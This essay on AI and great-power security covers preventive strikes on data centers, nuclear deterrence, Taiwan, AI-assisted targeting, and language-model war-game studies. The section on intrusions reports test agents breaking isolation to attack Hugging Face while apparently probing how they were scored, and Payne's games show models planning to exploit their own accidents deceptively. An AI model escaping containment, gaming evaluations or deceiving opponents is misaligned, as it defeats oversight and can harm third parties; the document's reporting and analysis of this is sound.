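The risk of sabotage or preventive attack depends on how countries build advanced AI. If a crucial training run needs one or two enormous sites, an attacker has only a few targets to hit. If the work is spread over many data centers, or the finished model has already been copied elsewhere, bombing will achieve little. Cyberattacks don't need to reach hundreds of buildings, and AI companies are still vulnerable to them. Miles Brundage writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International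 Security* (Kreps et al., 2025) that leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing their technology. Attackers who can steal a model may also be able to sabotage it.

Covert sabotage has a different weakness as a deterrent, because it cannot deter a victim that does not notice it. Training runs also fail for ordinary technical reasons, so a Chinese company could mistake its own error for sabotage. The Chinese government might then retaliate for an attack that never took place.

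Rehman and colleagues also point out that nobody has agreed when an attack should come. AI improves in many small steps, and spies may not be able to tell which are dangerous. Each government would watch the other with what Rehman and colleagues call "an intensity verging on paranoia". A government might attack too late if it waited for certainty, or start a war over an ordinary commercial model if it acted on early signs.

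Experts disagree about how easily an outsider could recognise a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman expect it to look very different from civilian AI and have few connections to the rest of the economy. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. In 2026 the strongest models were commercial products that both companies and armed forces could use, which fits Vaynman and Volpe's view better. A separate state project might be easier to recognise, but the public record shows no such project in either country.

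MAIM could also encourage the race it is supposed to prevent. A state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals attack may be able to stop them from attacking, so it has a reason to hurry and to hide its progress. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a related danger, in which each government rushes out an unfinished, unsafe system to keep its rival from deploying first.

Mazarr's deepest criticism is of the comparison with nuclear weapons. The Cold War was relatively stable because neither side could destroy the other's nuclear forces in a first strike, so each could wait, knowing it could retaliate. Under MAIM, states must be able to strike first and must threaten to do so. A government that waits too long loses its protection, so in a crisis it is under pressure to act quickly.

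Someone who accepts MAIM as a description of the world can reply that its instability is no reason to think it false. If governments would sabotage a bid for dominance anyway, it is safer for them to say so in advance and explain what would provoke them. This reply is fair, but it does not show that governments should build up the means to attack or make the threat more automatic. The objections about thresholds and bad intelligence apply fully to both of those steps.

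If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right to doubt that the first AGI would bring dominance, a country can recover from a rival building it first, and starting a war to prevent that makes little sense.

### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

The fear of a decisive lead is greatest if superintelligence could make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks this is unlikely. He expects that AGI will provide neither a perfect defence nor a reliable "splendid first strike", which would destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before it could use them. An attacker could never test such a complex plan in real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, keep critical systems off networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb.

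Destroying all of an enemy's weapons in one strike is hard even when the attack on each weapon is very likely to succeed. If an enemy has 300 separate weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only about 5 percent, assuming the outcomes are independent. Even at 99.9 percent for each weapon, there is roughly one chance in four that at least one survives. But the outcomes might not be independent. An AI that found a flaw in the enemy's command system could disable many weapons at once, which is why Fearon's point about disconnected systems and alternatives matters.

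If Fearon is right, even a country with huge economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine social cohesion. Attacking a rival's data centers would do little to reduce these dangers, since such groups could use models from elsewhere.

The best counterargument is that faster research could overcome today's defences sooner than expected. A paper on international security from OpenAI warns that a century of military science could take place every decade. The United States depends on submarines that enemies cannot find, and it plans to use them for decades. By 2040, according to the paper, science could have reached a point that planners did not expect until long after those submarines retire. OpenAI sells AI and has an interest in portraying it as powerful.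 But Fearon's argument relies partly on how hard it is to overcome today's defences, and nobody can be sure how long they will remain effective.

Karl Mueller, another contributor, emphasises that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Even if a disarming strike on a nuclear arsenal is impossible, fear that a rival will soon be capable of one could lead to a preventive attack. A commentary from LawAI predicts that countries with this fear would take great risks to keep their ability to threaten a nuclear strike. Fearon's argument can restrain leaders only if they know and believe it.

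Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies in the period before AGI, when countries cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She suggests that a fast and fairly transparent transition might be safer than a slow and secret one, and that AGI could later help governments predict how a crisis would develop. Brundage replies, in effect, that companies cut corners when they rush.

A faster transition shortens the period of uncertainty, as Kreps argues, but it also leaves a trailing country less time to catch up. Burdette and Demelash identify a rapid shift in power as one of the conditions that make a preventive attack more likely. Kreps's argument also depends on rivals being able to see each other's progress. She assumes that they could use published tests and estimates of computing power, but these provide little information about unreleased models. A fast transition without that transparency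 would combine the dangers that she and Brundage describe.

### Making an attack pointless

Governments can make preventive attacks less attractive without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. Mueller's chapter groups the options into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance or rewards. The earlier illustration shows their effects.

| Change in the illustration | Belief in a rival lead needed for an attack |
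|---|---|
| None (p = 0.5, L = 100, C = 15) | 0.3 |
| Better protection halves the chance of success | 0.6 |
| Better defences halve the loss from a rival lead | 0.6 |
| Attacking would also forfeit trade worth 10 | 0.5 |
| Retaliation raises the cost to 60 | No belief is high enough |

Retaliation looks strongest in the table, but it works only if the victim knows who attacked. A missile strike is obvious, but Mueller notes that a cyberattack, assassination or sabotage might remain covert. A government may also doubt that its rival would risk a major war over a damaged data center.

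Protection does not have this weakness. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks and develop ways to counter AI-enabled enemy forces. They call this "AGI Rideout" and draw inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the technology develops and to leave leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

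Rideout could restrain both sides. If American data centers are dispersed, hardened and backed up, China gains less from attacking them. If the United States can also defend itself against Chinese AI-enabled weapons, it has less to fear from a Chinese lead and less reason to attack first. People can easily overlook the second effect because they usually think of resilience as protection against someone else's aggression.

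Mazarr recommends a similar approach, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He adds better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. He does not expect the promises to be enough on their own, but they would be a foundation for further steps, such as cooperation against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons.

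He wants each country to know more about the other's AI, but he also suggests hiding and dispersing data centers, which would make them harder to watch. The Cold War offers a partial solution, since each superpower could count the other's missile submarines without being able to find them at sea. Governments might likewise disclose how much computing power they have while concealing some details of how they protect it. But large data centers are much harder to hide than submarines, so hardening them and keeping backup copies may be more useful than concealment.

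Better security can also make rivals more afraid of a decisive lead. They can expect any lead to be short if a country's secrets are easy to steal, but may fear a lasting monopoly once it locks down its laboratories. In the illustration, halving the chance of a successful attack raises the threshold to 0.6, but the added security backfires if it also raises the rival's estimated probability of a decisive lead from 0.2 to 0.7.

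The choice between MAIM and resilience depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. If a single breakthrough could give one country control over the rest, protecting its laboratories would remove a check on that country if it were reckless. Mazarr expects a long series of uneven advances, and thinks some fields, such as biology, are too complicated for intelligence alone to transform quickly. In that case, there is no single moment when an attack would save the losing country, and protecting laboratories mainly reduces the temptation to attack them. The record to 2026 fits his view better, because Chinese developers have kept matching American models within months, but it does not rule out a sudden change once AI systems do most AI research.

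### Planning for strikes in 2026

Preventive attack is now discussed in advice to the US government as well as in academic papers. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. *Superpowers and AGI* recommends a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

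According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes thinks cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and he calls attacks with missiles and bombs the most dangerous option. The CNAS report argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and power and might fail. This weakens the case for an attack. An exercise could be useful if it showed officials how much can go wrong. The report separately proposes better tracking of AI progress and diplomatic channels with China.

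The coverage left out much of that. TechRadar's headline turned an option that Stokes wanted officials to examine into a suggestion to bomb China. In China, Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* went further, comparing talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism and stressing how close CNAS is to official Washington. The state-linked paper has an obvious interest in making American policy look aggressive, but a Chinese military planner might sincerely conclude that it is, since former officials do return to government and often bring ideas with them. American planning to prevent a decisive Chinese lead can thus give China evidence that the United States intends to attack.

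Data centers have already become targets in war. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect enormous new computing sites to become high-value targets and think new hubs could change defence planning in the Indo-Pacific. The Iranian strikes show that missiles can put computing services out of action, and TechRadar takes them as a sign that such attacks are fairly effective. But Iran was already at war and was not trying to end an AI programme, so the strikes are poor evidence that a country would start a war to end one, or that it would succeed.

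### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely place for fear of a decisive AI lead to become part of an existing military dispute. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's AI chips. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States supplies Taiwan with weapons and has deliberately left unclear whether it would fight to defend the island. The last of Burdette and Demelash's four variables is whether governments think conflict is inevitable, and those that already plan for a war over Taiwan are closer to thinking so.

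American AI developers rely heavily on chips from Taiwan, while export controls keep the best ones from Chinese companies. If Chinese leaders came to believe that computing power would decide their rivalry with the United States, they might conclude that stopping production there would hurt American AI more than their own. A blockade could stop shipments of chips and essential materials without any bombing, and the consequences might seem less severe because China could tighten or relax it gradually.

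Such a blockade would be a poor way to stop an American project that was close to success, because the chips already in American data centers would keep working. The shortage would mainly limit what companies could build over the following years. A blockade would make more sense to a government that expected a long competition in which computing power accumulates, as China's apparently does. A belief in slow progress therefore lowers the risk of a sudden strike on data centers but does not remove the risk around Taiwan. China would still have strong reasons not to impose a blockade. It buys many less advanced chips from Taiwan, its trade would suffer badly, and the United States might go to war.

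Capturing the factories would be of limited use to China because they need foreign machines, materials, software and expertise, and would soon have trouble operating without them. Some American strategists have suggested destroying the factories if China invaded. This is meant to make an invasion less rewarding, but it also gives Beijing reason to think that Washington would rather lose the factories than see China control them.

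The United States and China could easily misread each other's motives. China might put pressure on Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an election or an arms sale, and American leaders worried about losing the AI race might interpret it as an attempt to cut off their chips. If the United States sent forces to protect the supply, Chinese leaders might interpret that as a move towards permanently separating the island from China. Neither government would have set out to fight over AI, but fear of a decisive lead would have made each think it had more to lose.

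Building advanced chip plants elsewhere, as TSMC is doing in Arizona, gradually reduces this danger by making a blockade less damaging to the United States. But during the transition, a Chinese leader who sees America's dependence on Taiwan as valuable leverage may be tempted to use that leverage before it shrinks further. Taiwanese officials worry that Washington will care less about defending the island once it can get its chips at home.

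## How AI in military use could escalate a crisis

In a confrontation over Taiwan, leaders might have only days or hours to decide what to do, and AI could add to the danger. Armed forces that find and attack targets faster leave diplomats less time to stop the fighting. Commanders may follow a flawed recommendation from an AI system. AI may also shape the warnings that reach the leaders of a nuclear power, even if only a human can order a launch. And if an AI agent breaks into a foreign network, the victim may blame a government that never ordered the attack. Recent wars provide some evidence about speed and trust in machines, but for nuclear decisions researchers have only simulations.

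### Faster targeting

To attack a target, an armed force has to find it, identify it, decide whether to hit it and assign a weapon. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. AI mostly shortens the early steps, because it can sort satellite images, drone video and intercepted messages much faster than analysts.

The United States used AI in this way when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Its main tool, the data company Palantir's Maven Smart System, includes Anthropic's model Claude. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven proposed hundreds of targets before the war, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Planning that used to take weeks could now happen almost in real time. According to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, about 20 people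 could do in hours what had once taken 2,000 analysts weeks. Much of this comes from anonymous sources, so it is only a rough guide to how much time AI saved.

O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, called the opening twice the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003, according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'*. American forces reached half that scale in 2003 without language models, and their other equipment has improved since, so AI can explain only part of the increase.

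The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In a slower campaign, a government can pause after the first attacks to see whether its opponent will accept terms, but a thousand strikes in a day leave no time for that. Killing the leader also removes the person best placed to accept terms. Khamenei's son now leads Iran, which was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November.

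Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted by O'Connor, thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The systems generate as many valuable targets as possible, but they do not assess whether more strikes will win the war. Trump decided to attack, so this does not mean AI caused the war. But a leader who expects fast targeting to bring a quick victory has one less reason to avoid fighting.

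Rivals will also prepare for such attacks. A government that expects an attack to destroy a thousand targets on the first day has reason to fire its missiles before they are destroyed, and to let local commanders act without waiting for orders. Both steps make inadvertent escalation more likely. A local commander who has lost contact with the capital may mistake a limited attack for the start of an invasion.

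In Ukraine, AI has mainly changed individual weapons. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so developers have built drones that can keep following a target after losing contact. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think-tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. This makes the fighting near the front deadlier, but it is hard to identify a case where it drew another country into the war or opened a new front.

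AI may have widened Israel's bombing of Gaza by adding targets whom analysts would never have had time to find. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

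### Trust in a flawed recommendation

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when their own judgement or other evidence should overrule it. It is more dangerous when they have little time to check the recommendation. Experiments suggest that people's knowledge of AI also affects how much they rely on it.

A mistaken strike can begin with outdated data. Suppose a database still lists a building as part of a military base after it has become a school. An AI system that relies on the database may rank the building as a target and supply precise coordinates. The coordinates look reliable because they are precise, and an officer with hundreds of other targets to review approves the strike. The victims see a precise attack on a school and conclude that it was deliberate.

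Something similar happened on the American side of the Iran war, though nobody has established that AI played a part. According to preliminary Pentagon findings reported by Money.bg, a US cruise missile probably hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 165 people, mostly girls aged 7 to 12. Sources familiar with the findings said the strike relied on outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Public satellite images showed that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017.

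Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. People working without AI could have made the same mistake, since the database was wrong, but faster targeting gives them less time to notice an old entry. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the Trump administration had cut the staff responsible for preventing civilian casualties, so fewer people were available to catch mistakes as the number of strikes rose.

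AI can lead to more mistaken strikes even if it lowers the error rate, because it can also let a military strike more targets. Suppose an air force used to strike 4,000 targets in a campaign and got 2 percent of them wrong, or 80. If AI halves the error rate but lets the air force strike 12,000 targets, it will get 120 wrong. Any one of those mistakes could widen the war if it killed citizens of another power. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had picked the wrong building, and many people in China still believe that the attack was deliberate. China and the United States were not fighting each other then. During a battle near Taiwan, Chinese leaders would have even less reason to believe that such a strike was an accident.

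Human approval is a weak protection if the person approving lacks time, independent information or the authority to refuse. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that analysts must know when to question machine recommendations. To do so, they need to see the evidence behind a recommendation and know how old that evidence is.

### Who sets the limits

The war coincided with a dispute over who decides what military AI may do. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains, would not let a supplier dictate how it used technology it had acquired. On 27 February 2026, the day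 before the attack on Iran, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries.

The Pentagon kept using Claude in the war because it depended on the model too heavily to remove it quickly. In March Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the designation. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude" (The Week, *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*). On 27 August she ruled that the designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. One of her reasons, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, was that days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology, which made little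 sense if he thought the company might sabotage it.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. The majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

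Anthropic's two restrictions would have done little to slow the escalation in Iran. Humans still approved the strikes, so Maven was not a fully autonomous weapon, and Claude could help propose a thousand targets a day without breaking either restriction. The restriction on autonomous weapons would matter if an armed force wanted to remove human approval to go even faster. Even then, another supplier might allow what Anthropic had refused.

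The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments should decide how to fight wars, and that commanders need to know whether a tool will work in battle. But no American law bans fully autonomous weapons, so a promise to use AI only lawfully does not settle the main question about escalation.

### Nuclear warning and the pressure to launch

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI can still influence those decisions. Satellites and radars collect signals, analysts judge whether they show an attack, and advisers prepare options for the leader. If AI interprets the signals or drafts the options, its mistakes may affect the leader's decision even when the leader keeps full authority.

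A warning system can be very accurate and still give mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Let p be the chance that an attack is under way before the alarm sounds, d the chance that the system detects a real attack, and f the chance that it gives a false alarm when there is none. After an alarm, the chance of a real attack is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

Suppose an AI warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time when there is no attack. If the chance of an attack beforehand is 1 in 1,000, an alarm is right only about 9 percent of the time, and a leader who knows only that the system is "99 percent accurate" will badly overestimate the danger. If the chance beforehand is 10 percent, the same alarm is right about 92 percent of the time. How a leader should respond therefore depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed before the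 alarm. A leader who already fears the rival too much will find a false alarm far more convincing than the evidence justifies.

People can judge a warning using knowledge that was not built into the system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a few American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Rendall and colleagues worry that AI short of superintelligence might miss factors that people grasp intuitively, and that an adversary could manipulate it. An officer who had seen such an AI perform well for years might be less willing than Petrov was to overrule it.

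Fear of a disarming strike adds time pressure, because leaders who expect one, even wrongly, have a reason to launch before they lose their weapons. Some governments may respond by automating retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to make retaliation possible after an attack had killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Automation may also help in bargaining. In *AI Arms and Influence*, discussed below, Kenneth Payne mentions survey experiments suggesting that automated nuclear threats can be more credible because they reduce human control. A government might therefore give up control in advance, when doing so seems safe, and regret it during a false alarm.

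Governments may also respond by building more kinds of weapons. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) note that even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade, while AI could help an enemy find ways around them much sooner. They suggest preparing a wide range of other weapons so that the United States could always retaliate, but admit that this could start a destabilising arms race. All three work or have worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and they recommend a larger role for such laboratories. They are right that procurement is slow, but more weapons would not reduce the risk of a false alarm.

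### War games between language models

Researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated crises, partly because governments are already trying them as advisers. The early results came from models that are now obsolete. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight imaginary nations interact for 14 turns, each representing a day. One language model controlled all eight nations in each run. On every turn, each nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times. They scored actions by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

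None of the models significantly reduced tensions over time, and all of them built up their armed forces. GPT-3.5 escalated most. In a scenario that began without any conflict, its average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. In the four models that developers had trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, nuclear attacks made up at most 0.21 percent of actions, but GPT-3.5 took so many actions that it still averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks every two simulated weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. A version of GPT-4 without the safety training launched nuclear attacks in about 7 percent of its actions, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

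*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how GPT models and national security experts handled a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The 214 experts, in 48 teams, first set rules for a new AI weapon on American ships. The weapon then misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia, and the teams had to plan a response. Three GPT models went through the same scenario separately.

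Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9, so the newer models were less like the experts. All three chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also let the AI weapon select targets more often. When the briefing included the president's priorities, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, which is a serious weakness in a tool for predicting what particular leaders will do.

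In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

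At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. For each model, the table shows the share of its games in which it crossed each of three thresholds.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
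| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two by escalating GPT-5.2's already extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline and lost all of them to the other models, but in games with a deadline it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75 percent. A government that tested such a model only in slow, open-ended scenarios would wrongly conclude that it was cautious. The deadline games also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

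Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", and their design may have encouraged escalation. The game had winners and losers, some of the models' briefings included the message that an opportunity might not come again, and losing at the deadline was final. No people played the same game, so we cannot tell how much more aggressive the models were than human players would have been.

Jensen and colleagues later found much more restraint with a different method. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios. Each scenario had many versions, and they posed each version five times. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, though the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

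This is not a replication of Payne's study, and the two results are less contradictory than they look. Payne measured the share of games with at least one nuclear attack, while Jensen and colleagues measured the share of single answers that chose one. In Payne's games, the two players together made about 31 choices on average. If each choice independently had a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear attack, about 47 percent of games would include at least one, still far below Payne's 95 percent. The rest of the gap probably arose because the games were competitive, so each aggressive move gave the other side a reason to respond.

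Unreliable advice may be a more immediate problem than aggressive advice. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the questions. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found a difference that is harder to defend: some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

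None of these studies shows what a government would do. A model playing a president has no family in the target city and no generals or allies who might object. It produces text that resembles its training data, which includes much Cold War writing about escalation. Real leaders can also delay, ask for more information or telephone the other side, but many of the tests left out these options. The games are more useful as tests of the models. They suggest that an adviser who asks a model only once, under a deadline, may get one answer when asking again or rewording the question would have produced the opposite.

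### Intrusions without a clear culprit

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The test was supposed to keep them isolated, but about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No government was involved, and METR, which investigated, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

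The delay in identifying the attacker matters most for international crises. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. In each case the company eventually explained what had happened, but in a military crisis a government might have to respond before the company knew.

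Suppose American AI agents entered a Chinese government portal while the two navies faced each other near Taiwan. Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to servers rented by an American company that also worked for the Pentagon. Hundreds of agents working together could look like a large, well-funded operation. If Washington said it was a laboratory accident, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe an explanation that a guilty government would also give. It might disconnect networks, raise the alert level of its forces or break into American systems in return. American officials who knew nothing about the accident could see those steps as preparations for war.

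Payne's accident rule simulated this problem, since a player could not tell whether its opponent had escalated by mistake. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games. Some models planned to exploit their own accidents by letting the opponent think they were reckless. A real government would have more ways to explain an accident, but its opponent would also have reason to suspect it was lying.

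States also use AI agents deliberately. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. It said AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions, and that a small number of the attempts had succeeded. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence and had published limited technical evidence when it made this attribution, and Beijing routinely denies such accusations. If Anthropic was right, people working for China used an American model, which shows that knowing the model behind an attack is little help in identifying who is responsible.

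Uncontrolled agents also weaken deterrence, because once everyone knows that such accidents happen, a state can attack on purpose and blame a runaway agent. Generous and colleagues also warn that a powerful AI outside anyone's control could become an attacker that no threat would deter. The incidents of 2026 fell far short of that, since the companies could still stop their agents.

Most intrusions would probably not start a war. Governments constantly spy on each other's networks and usually respond with sanctions, indictments or spying of their own. A break-in that only copies data leaves time for an investigation. The danger is much greater if the target is a power grid, a missile-warning system or a nuclear command network, because investigators may be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack, and waiting for proof could mean losing the ability to respond. Companies could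 reduce this danger by keeping records that link AI agents' actions to a particular test, and governments could agree in advance whom to call.

### When AI could prevent a mistake

AI could also make crises safer. Human leaders get tired, frightened and angry, and they see what they expect to see. Rendall and colleagues worry about racing, but they cite scholars who think advanced AI could reduce misperception because it may be less prone to these failings. It could also help monitor arms control agreements. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, the older models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not uniformly aggressive.

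Faster analysis can give a leader more time to think. If a missile warning leaves 15 minutes and analysts need 10 to assess it, the leader has 5 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the assessment to 3 minutes, the leader has 12. The benefit disappears if commanders use the saved time to strike sooner, or if leaders agree to shorter deadlines because the system is fast.

AI lets armed forces strike more targets, but it could also stop them from striking some by mistake. The Minab strike may be the best example. A system that compared every proposed target with recent satellite images might have detected that the building was no longer part of the military site. Even a system no better than a human analyst could have helped by checking thousands of old database entries that no human had time to review.

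There is little evidence so far that military use of AI has reduced civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examined early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased after the introduction of AI, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. Other changes in the campaign could explain the increase, so this does not prove that AI made strikes more dangerous, but it does count against claims that AI had already made them safer.

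AI warnings may also be least reliable when leaders need them most. The models in Payne's games usually predicted their opponents well, but some failed badly near a deadline. In one game, Gemini's analysis included the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats were hiding preparations for a real strike, but it predicted only another threat. GPT-5.2 then made an extreme move that the accident rule turned into full nuclear war. Good average accuracy would have hidden this weakness, because few turns in a crisis are decisive.

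Whether AI calms or worsens a crisis therefore depends partly on what armed forces ask it to do. Feldstein says they now use targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. A military that wanted fewer mistakes would spend some of the time AI saves on checking the age of its data, looking for innocent explanations of a warning, and asking the system again to see whether its recommendation changes. But a commander who fears the enemy will strike first may see those checks as a dangerous delay.

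## What the public knows about AI, and what knowing more changes

Voters, journalists and legislators can question how governments use AI in targeting and warning systems, even though few of them will ever see one. Whether they ask good questions depends on what they know about AI's abilities, its failures and rivals' progress. Each kind of knowledge may affect opinion differently. Someone who learns that AI can break into computer networks may want stricter rules, or may want their own country to have the best system first. Learning that AI makes confident mistakes could make the same person wary of letting it choose targets. Learning that China is a few months behind could calm the fear of losing, or make the lead seem worth defending. Surveys can show which beliefs go together, but showing that one causes another usually takes an experiment.

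### How much people know

Almost all Americans have heard of AI. In February 2026, 48 percent said they had heard or read a lot about it, up from 26 percent in 2022, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The figure had already reached 47 percent in 2025, before Pew dropped a short introduction to the question, so the new wording explains little of the rise.

Many also consider themselves well informed. In Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a June survey of 3,152 adults, 68 percent called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60 percent in 2025. But the answers depend on the choices offered, and it is easier to claim to be "somewhat knowledgeable" than to know "a good amount". Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that 47 percent of Americans felt they knew a great deal (12 percent) or a good amount (35 percent) about AI.

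People appear to know less about AI when they are asked factual questions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries two quiz questions about AI, and only 25 people got both right. The questions were hard, and the survey took place in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also found that knowledge was "broad, but not deep" in a newer poll of 2,000 Americans (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

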